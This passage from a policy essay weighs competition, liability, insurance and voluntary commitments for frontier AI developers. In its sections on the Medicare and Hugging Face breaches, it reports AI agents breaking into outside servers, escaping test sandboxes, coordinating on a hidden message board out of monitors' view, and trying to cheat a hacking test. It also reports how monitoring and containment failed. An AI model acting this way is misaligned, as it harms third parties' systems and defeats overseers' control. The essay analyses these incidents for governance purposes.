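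The argument also covers only misuse, not accidents. If OpenAI had isolated its agents properly in July, they wouldn't have broken into Hugging Face, whatever other companies were doing. A careful company can prevent its own accidents without anybody's cooperation, and this is the best reason to keep its limits even when its rivals don't.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI) explains that the policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) says it wanted its approach to be "exportable", meaning that others could adopt it.

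On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the pledge to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. GovAI describes the main justification as a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

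This is almost exactly what the two-firm game predicts, and Anthropic had probably committed itself more firmly to safety than any of its rivals. But the explanation comes from the company itself, and a company that had simply tired of a burdensome promise would have given the same one. People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one side pointed out that an early text about such commitments had mentioned escape clauses. The other found it strange to read a promise to delay as including "unless other groups are not also delaying". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word.

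On the wording alone, I think the critics have the stronger case. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that the company had put off training its next model for six weeks, according to Ya Libnan. A company facing competition can still choose to slow down without a pledge, but its rivals and the public can't count on it to do so.

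### The calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever becomes necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

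The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone. They are well placed to know, and many of them would lose money if development slowed. But people in a race also find it comfortable to believe that they can't stop unless everyone does. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that a company would fail if it resisted.

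Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm like the one in July could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
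3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed alone to the first step, letting in evaluators. This fits the assurance game quite well, because evaluators supply the verification the game needs, and letting them in is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. A company that took the second step alone would lose its position, and Amodei didn't offer to do so. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulation of all US frontier companies would be the most effective method, since it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

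By 30 November he was asking Congress for a legal mandate. Ya Libnan reports that his second essay suggested independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The wait would badly hurt a company that adopted it alone, but it would do much less harm if the whole industry had to wait, because if five companies each lose 90 days, none of them falls behind the others.

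Critics distrust Anthropic's call for a rule that slows every AI company equally, because such a rule tends to keep the leader ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. The American Conservative adds that heavy compliance costs would stifle new companies, and that METR, the research group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has funding and family ties to people at Anthropic. These are good reasons for somebody other than Anthropic to write the rule and choose the evaluators, but they don't show that Anthropic is wrong about the race or that it could safely slow down alone.

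### Do companies compete on safety?

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and its rivals copy it. If customers reward caution, a company that drops a limit while its rivals keep it earns less than if it had kept it too, as in the assurance game.

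There is some evidence that one careful company can hold a limit alone. Karpf, who does not admire Anthropic, describes it as beating OpenAI at its own game, so its reputation for caution has evidently not ruined it. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in September. Businesses also have reason to prefer an AI agent that follows instructions to one that strays from its task and breaks into systems.

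But customers mostly reward safety that they can see and that protects them. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model whose developer kept it isolated during training, because the benefit goes to strangers and the bank can't check the claim. The race to the top therefore works best at improving ordinary reliability and worst at preventing the rare, large harms to outsiders that worry Hinton. Amodei now says that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and he is asking Congress for a mandate, which he wouldn't need to do if his company's example had been enough.

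### Would an agreement be legal?

In the two-firm game, an enforceable agreement would raise both companies' payoffs from 3 to 6. In the United States, it might also violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. They judge other agreements by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. A promise to slow development looks a lot like a limit on output. A joint project on safety research would be much easier to defend in court if each company set its own timetable.

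Good motives may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree on a limit together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao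 (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, since antitrust law is a small obstacle to sharing safety research but a serious one to agreeing on the pace of development. Official guidance from 2014 allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, and something similar would probably cover warnings about dangerous model behaviour. But Mondaq notes that this guidance doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown would require. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress.

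An exemption would remove the legal risk, but it wouldn't make any company join an agreement or stay in one. A company that dropped out would still get its 8. A law that set the same limit for every developer wouldn't require rivals to agree, and it could penalize dropping out.

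## Are lawsuits after the harm enough?

The law can let each AI company choose its own precautions and then make it pay for any harm it causes, as liability law does for most products. Liability covers every developer, but it doesn't require them to keep any particular limit set in advance. Jensen Huang would rely mostly on this kind of law. Hinton objects that the lawsuits come too late, as they did with thalidomide.

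### A sound decision for the company

The case for legal pressure holds even when companies judge risks correctly. Suppose a company would earn an extra $2 billion by skipping three months of tests. It correctly estimates that skipping them adds $3 billion of expected harm, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. If $0.5 billion of that would fall on the company and $2.5 billion on strangers, the company gains $1.5 billion by skipping the tests, while society loses $1 billion overall. Better forecasts wouldn't change the decision, because the $2.5 billion is an externality, a cost the company doesn't pay.

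The same reasoning can make a company too cautious. A model that speeds up medical research may be worth far more to patients than they pay for it, so a company that counts only its own revenue might hold it back too long. The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI can have such benefits, but thinks governments should reward them directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing developers from paying for harm would be a poorly targeted subsidy, because those who caused the most harm would gain the most.

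Economists usually want whoever causes an externality to pay for it. Weil argues that a tax works well for carbon dioxide because people can measure emissions but can hardly ever trace a particular flood to a particular factory. With AI, nobody can reliably measure how much risk a new model adds, but investigators can often trace a harm to one system and the company behind it. In the example above, a company that expected to pay for the full $3 billion would run the tests without an official ordering it to.

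### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four conditions that help decide between liability and regulation:

1. whether the companies or the authorities know more about the risk
2. whether the party that causes the harm could pay for all of it
3. whether that party might escape a lawsuit
4. what each system costs to run

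Shavell thought the law was broadly right to leave ordinary accidents to liability and to regulate major health and environmental hazards directly.

Frontier AI companies know more about their models than a regulator would, which is a reason to rely on liability. They run the tests and keep the logs, and a regulator would have to get much of its information from them. But they don't always know what their own models are doing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face, days later. Liability gives a company a reason to look for risks, but it can't make the company act on a risk it has missed.

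Liability costs little to run until someone sues, while a regulator needs staff and paperwork even in years when nothing goes wrong. Liability is therefore the cheaper system for overseeing thousands of small developers whose models will probably never hurt anyone. It saves much less with frontier developers, because there are only a few of them to inspect and a trial about how an AI agent escaped its test environment would need expensive experts on both sides.

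A bigger problem is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a planned model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the precaution leaves society $4 billion better off on average. But the company is worth only $50 billion, so a disaster would bankrupt it and the victims would bear the other $450 billion. The precaution therefore reduces the company's own expected loss by only 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is less than the precaution costs, so the company declines to take it.

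In this example, a company worth more than $100 billion would buy the precaution. The largest AI developers are worth more than that, so the threat of liability would probably be enough for them. Liability is a weaker deterrent when disasters are rarer and larger. If the model had a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm would still be $5 billion, but only a company worth more than $1 trillion would pay for the precaution. As Weil explains in the magazine Noema, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to limit the harm beyond that point.

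### The Medicare breach

Victims can't sue over a harm they haven't noticed. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

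OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. That was 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI attributed the delay in notifying the government after discovering the breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

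The government was slow too. Staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office didn't hear about it for nine days. Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

OpenAI deserves some credit for finding and reporting a breach that the victim had missed. Liability alone gives companies little reason to look for harms or report them, because reporting a harm can invite a lawsuit that silence would usually avoid. Doubt about who caused a harm also weakens the incentive that liability creates. If the $50 billion company had an even chance of escaping blame for the disaster, perhaps because nobody could prove which model was responsible, its expected loss would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion.

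Even a successful lawsuit over the Medicare breach might not cost OpenAI much. The agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, so compensation would probably cover little more than repairs and staff time. But an agent that can break into one government server could do far more damage on another. Criminal charges may also be possible, since Australia prohibits computer intrusions and a government taskforce is examining whether anyone broke the law. But serious crimes usually require intent, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend".

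Some of Shavell's conditions therefore favor regulation for frontier AI, while others favor liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) offers a way to combine the two. In the model, regulation falls short because regulators don't know enough about the risk, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Neither is always better, and society generally does best by using both.

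### What existing law has reached

In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), writes that longstanding laws, including product liability and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), already cover how companies develop and release AI. She disagrees with AI executives, who sometimes talk as if no law applied to them yet. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout adds that companies often say they didn't mean to cause harm, and that investigators don't normally drop the matter when they hear this.

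The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has begun to test these claims. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

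By early November the FTC had taken no enforcement action, but Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, so an investigation can pressure a company before any court rules. The reach of the FTC's powers is less clear. They mainly protect consumers, and the Medicare breach harmed a government agency that was not acting as OpenAI's customer. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

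On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts over ChatGPT, which people were already using. They allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

California's lawsuit of 16 November is more relevant to frontier development, because it concerns models that OpenAI was still testing. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let experimental agents attack outsiders. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI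 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If California wins, it will have shown that existing law can cover internal testing.

The fines could be very small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both OpenAI entities responsible, the total would be $400,000. But a court might count many more violations, such as one for every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

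Such an order would set a real limit, but only for OpenAI. A company spokesman complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If he is right, a rule that covers all of them would make more sense.

Arizona has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over an apparent intrusion into banks by AI agents, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. The investigation may not lead to charges. So existing law covers quite a lot in principle, but the main cases are too new to show whether it changes what companies do.

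History suggests that courts can stop a dangerous practice but may do so late. The Los Angeles Times column describes hydraulic mining, in which miners blasted away hillsides with water to expose gold. A court order in effect outlawed it in 1884, with no new statute, but by then it had devastated the Sacramento Valley.

### The best case for liability

The main attraction of liability for a technology that changes every few months is that legislators don't have to foresee how a model might go wrong, as they would to write a safety rule. The law only has to make the developer pay if the model does go wrong. No legislature needed to predict, for example, that an agent researching medical spending would break into a server.

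In his essay, Weil responds to the scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use liability mostly to fill gaps until regulators take over. He thinks regulators will make some rules too strict and others too lax because they understand frontier AI less well than the companies do. Rules can also spread existing safety practices, but they are poor at making companies invent better ones, which matters a great deal because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company that pays for all the harm it causes saves money whenever it finds a new safeguard, whether or not a rule requires it.

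That incentive depends on strict liability. Under negligence, the more common rule, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so a company that follows standard practice can often avoid paying even if it could have done better. Under strict liability, the company pays no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Strict liability also spares juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field where experts disagree.

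Strict liability could discourage useful work, because a developer who pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may drop a model that society would want. Weil argues that liability would discourage such work only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, but this doesn't fully account for the problem. His subsidies could correct it, but only if governments aim them well, and he doubts that governments can aim safety rules well.

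### Charging for near misses

Strict liability would not change the $50 billion company's decision, because the company still can't lose more than $50 billion. Weil's answer is to charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and recruits 100 people by deception. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages. The company pays while it still has the money, and its rivals learn how much they could owe for taking similar risks.

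One weakness is that near misses are uncertain. A company that thinks it has a one in ten chance of facing the $2 billion award will count it as $200 million. In the earlier example, the company needs another $0.5 billion of expected savings before the $1 billion precaution is worth buying. If the precaution would also prevent a near miss that is otherwise 10% likely, a punitive award above $5 billion would be enough. If the near miss is only 1% likely, the award would have to be more than $50 billion, which is more than the company has.

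Weil acknowledges this limit and adds that the cheapest way to prevent small harms may do little to prevent catastrophes. For instance, a company might train its model to stop deceiving patients without making it less likely to deceive people when the stakes are higher.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A legislature could drop that requirement, but the constitutional limit on the size of awards would be harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and with less evidence because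 nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance can work before there has been a near miss. Suppose the law requires the $50 billion company to buy $100 billion of cover before release, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Without the precaution, the premium is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Spending $1 billion on the precaution now saves the company that premium plus its own expected loss of $0.5 billion, for a total of $1.5 billion, so the company takes the precaution.

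This works only if the insurer can pay $100 billion and can tell that the precaution is effective. If a disaster would bankrupt the insurer, it will charge too little for the risk. Ordinary harm is much easier to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms so far, but treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem.

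A government can make catastrophes easier to insure by capping what a developer owes. The United States did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance up to a limit and left the public with most of the risk above it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents. Weil opposes copying the nuclear model because he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The example supports his view, since the company would save money by skipping the precaution under any cap below $100 billion.

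Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money to insure itself couldn't deploy the model. He calls this a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation in advance, but it may involve more regulation than that suggests. Some public body would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how much insurance each requires, and an insurer's refusal could keep a model off the market before it had hurt anyone.

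### Harms that no one can sue over

For some harms, none of these repairs works. A victim may win a judgment that a foreign court won't enforce. Election disinformation may affect millions of people without giving any of them a claim for compensation. The incentive to avoid lawsuits also fails if a company can't stop a hostile state from stealing its model, however much the company stands to lose.

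Liability is also hard to apply when a developer contributes to harm by speeding up its rivals. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing an open-weight model. If terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court might plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese laboratories learned from the model, OpenAI rushed out a system to stay ahead of them, and that system caused a disaster. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for its contribution. He therefore suggests that open releases may need some direct regulation.

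## How well have limits set by companies held?

AI companies have mostly kept promises that required little of them, but they have a worse record on promises that require a lot or are hard for outsiders to check. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, which show what companies say they do more reliably than what they actually do.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release, protect them from theft and tell the public what the models could and couldn't do, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept these promises.

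Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 for each company, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the other cases.

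The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple did worst with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so people can recognise them. Companies that don't make such models passed automatically, but the eight that do still averaged 84%.

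The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the average can't be above 21% if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, and some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. But the scoring was sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes it impossible to detect child sexual exploitation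 there. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company gets a point for an action even if it would have taken it without signing. OpenAI had already hired outsiders to look for dangers in GPT-4 before it made any promise to the White House.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety index

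At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a much more demanding promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. A company might have to give up a valuable product to keep this promise. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral.

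The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, regularly grades companies on their safety frameworks and other precautions. In a 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+ and OpenAI got a C, according to Mreža's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*. Only those two and Google DeepMind reported any tests for high-risk abilities, such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism.

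AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Anthropic again ranked first on safety in July 2026, with another C+. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using public data and information the companies supplied. No company got an A in any category, and all nine failed on protection against existential threats.

These grades are partly opinions about what a company ought to do, so a bad grade doesn't mean a company broke its own limits. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral and xAI, didn't answer FLI's survey, which probably lowered their grades. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of publishing open-weight models.

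The 2026 index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the red lines at which they had said they would stop development, according to the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. This is more serious than a C grade, and people can check it without relying on FLI's grades by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. All four companies had signed in Seoul. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause is the best-known case, but the finding suggests it wasn't the only one. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) says the companies backed away quietly.

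A company can have good reasons to change its framework, since the first versions were guesses about models nobody had built yet. But a threshold protects people only if it still applies when a model reaches it, and each of these companies could rewrite its thresholds as its models approached them. AFP reports that several companies have also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

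### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tests many of its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model can reach. In the tests that led to the July 2026 breach, the sandboxes were mainly meant to keep the agents off the internet and to stop agents with separate tasks from communicating with one another.

Both limits failed. The agents set up a message board on one of OpenAI's internal services, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's systems.

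The agents were trying to cheat on a difficult hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring software would reject it. They carried on for days without improving their scores.

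OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. When the agents' activity crashed the internal service in early July, security staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests. The people in charge didn't know about the message board, and within days the agents had a new one.

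Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI already had better safeguards and wasn't using them. It left out several layers of control that protected the models it sold to customers, because it wanted to see what the models could do in this test. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the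 break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, since the company had improved its monitoring by studying this incident.

OpenAI therefore seems to have had the tightest limits where customers would notice a failure and looser ones where a failure would mostly hurt strangers, as we would expect from the externality argument. OpenAI need not have had bad intentions, because testing a model without its usual restraints is a sensible way to learn how dangerous it is. But such a test needs stronger containment than ordinary use, and the containment had been failing since May.

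Afterwards, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and made monitoring mandatory whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An early test of the new system came on 20 September, when a research model reached a public chatbot. The alert came within minutes, a great improvement on the weeks that passed in May and June, but OpenAI took hours to stop the run. Either the alert was in the most severe category and staff seem to have missed the company's new deadline, or OpenAI put a model's escape onto the internet in a lower category.

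Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios reports that both companies said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Restraint without a law

Companies have also restrained themselves when no law required it. After the breach, OpenAI paused a form of training for the models it planned to release next, put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety work. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. These choices delayed the companies' work and probably cost them a lot of money, which is hard to explain if executives care only about profit.

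OpenAI also published a long report on the breach, with unflattering details that few companies would volunteer. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that training may have taught the models some of the behaviour behind the attack, because it sometimes rewarded agents for cheating.

It is hard to tell how voluntary this was. The week OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to look careful. OpenAI also paused training after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it decided when the pause would end. This is good evidence that a company will slow down after a scare, but weaker evidence that it will stop at a limit it set in advance, before anything has gone wrong and while its rivals carry on.

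### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The document is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into systems.
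2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

If OpenAI had applied the second layer properly in May, it might have discovered that its monitoring software wasn't running on the hacking tests. The accord therefore targets a real weakness. But it has no common auditor, prescribed testing method, or penalty. It also doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must stop, so companies promise less under it than they did in the Seoul commitments.

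Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that future commitments should be precise, suited to each type of company and open to public checking. The accord does poorly on all three. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as OpenAI. The auditors report to each company's board, so the public may never learn what they find.

The companies later met members of the administration's AI task force, on 3 December, and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, at least on whether an auditor exists.

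The accord might also lead to something stricter, since its text acknowledges that its measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. But Trump has described the approach as "self-policing", so a law isn't the obvious next step.

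### Outside evaluators

In September, Dario Amodei offered to let evaluators work inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

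Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said it had told its existing evaluators that they control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the whole text, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made major cuts. Reuters also found that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October, so its early demands may have been a starting point for negotiation.

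The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who sees how a company trains its best model knows something a rival would pay a great deal for. But the public may need the same information to judge the risk, and the company decides what to withhold.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best example so far of how this works in practice. Researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then removed confidential information from their report. The two groups stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got and said the editing had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

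The researchers also admitted that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about what to write and what to cut. Even honest evaluators who aren't paid by OpenAI have a reason to soften their criticism if they depend on its invitation.

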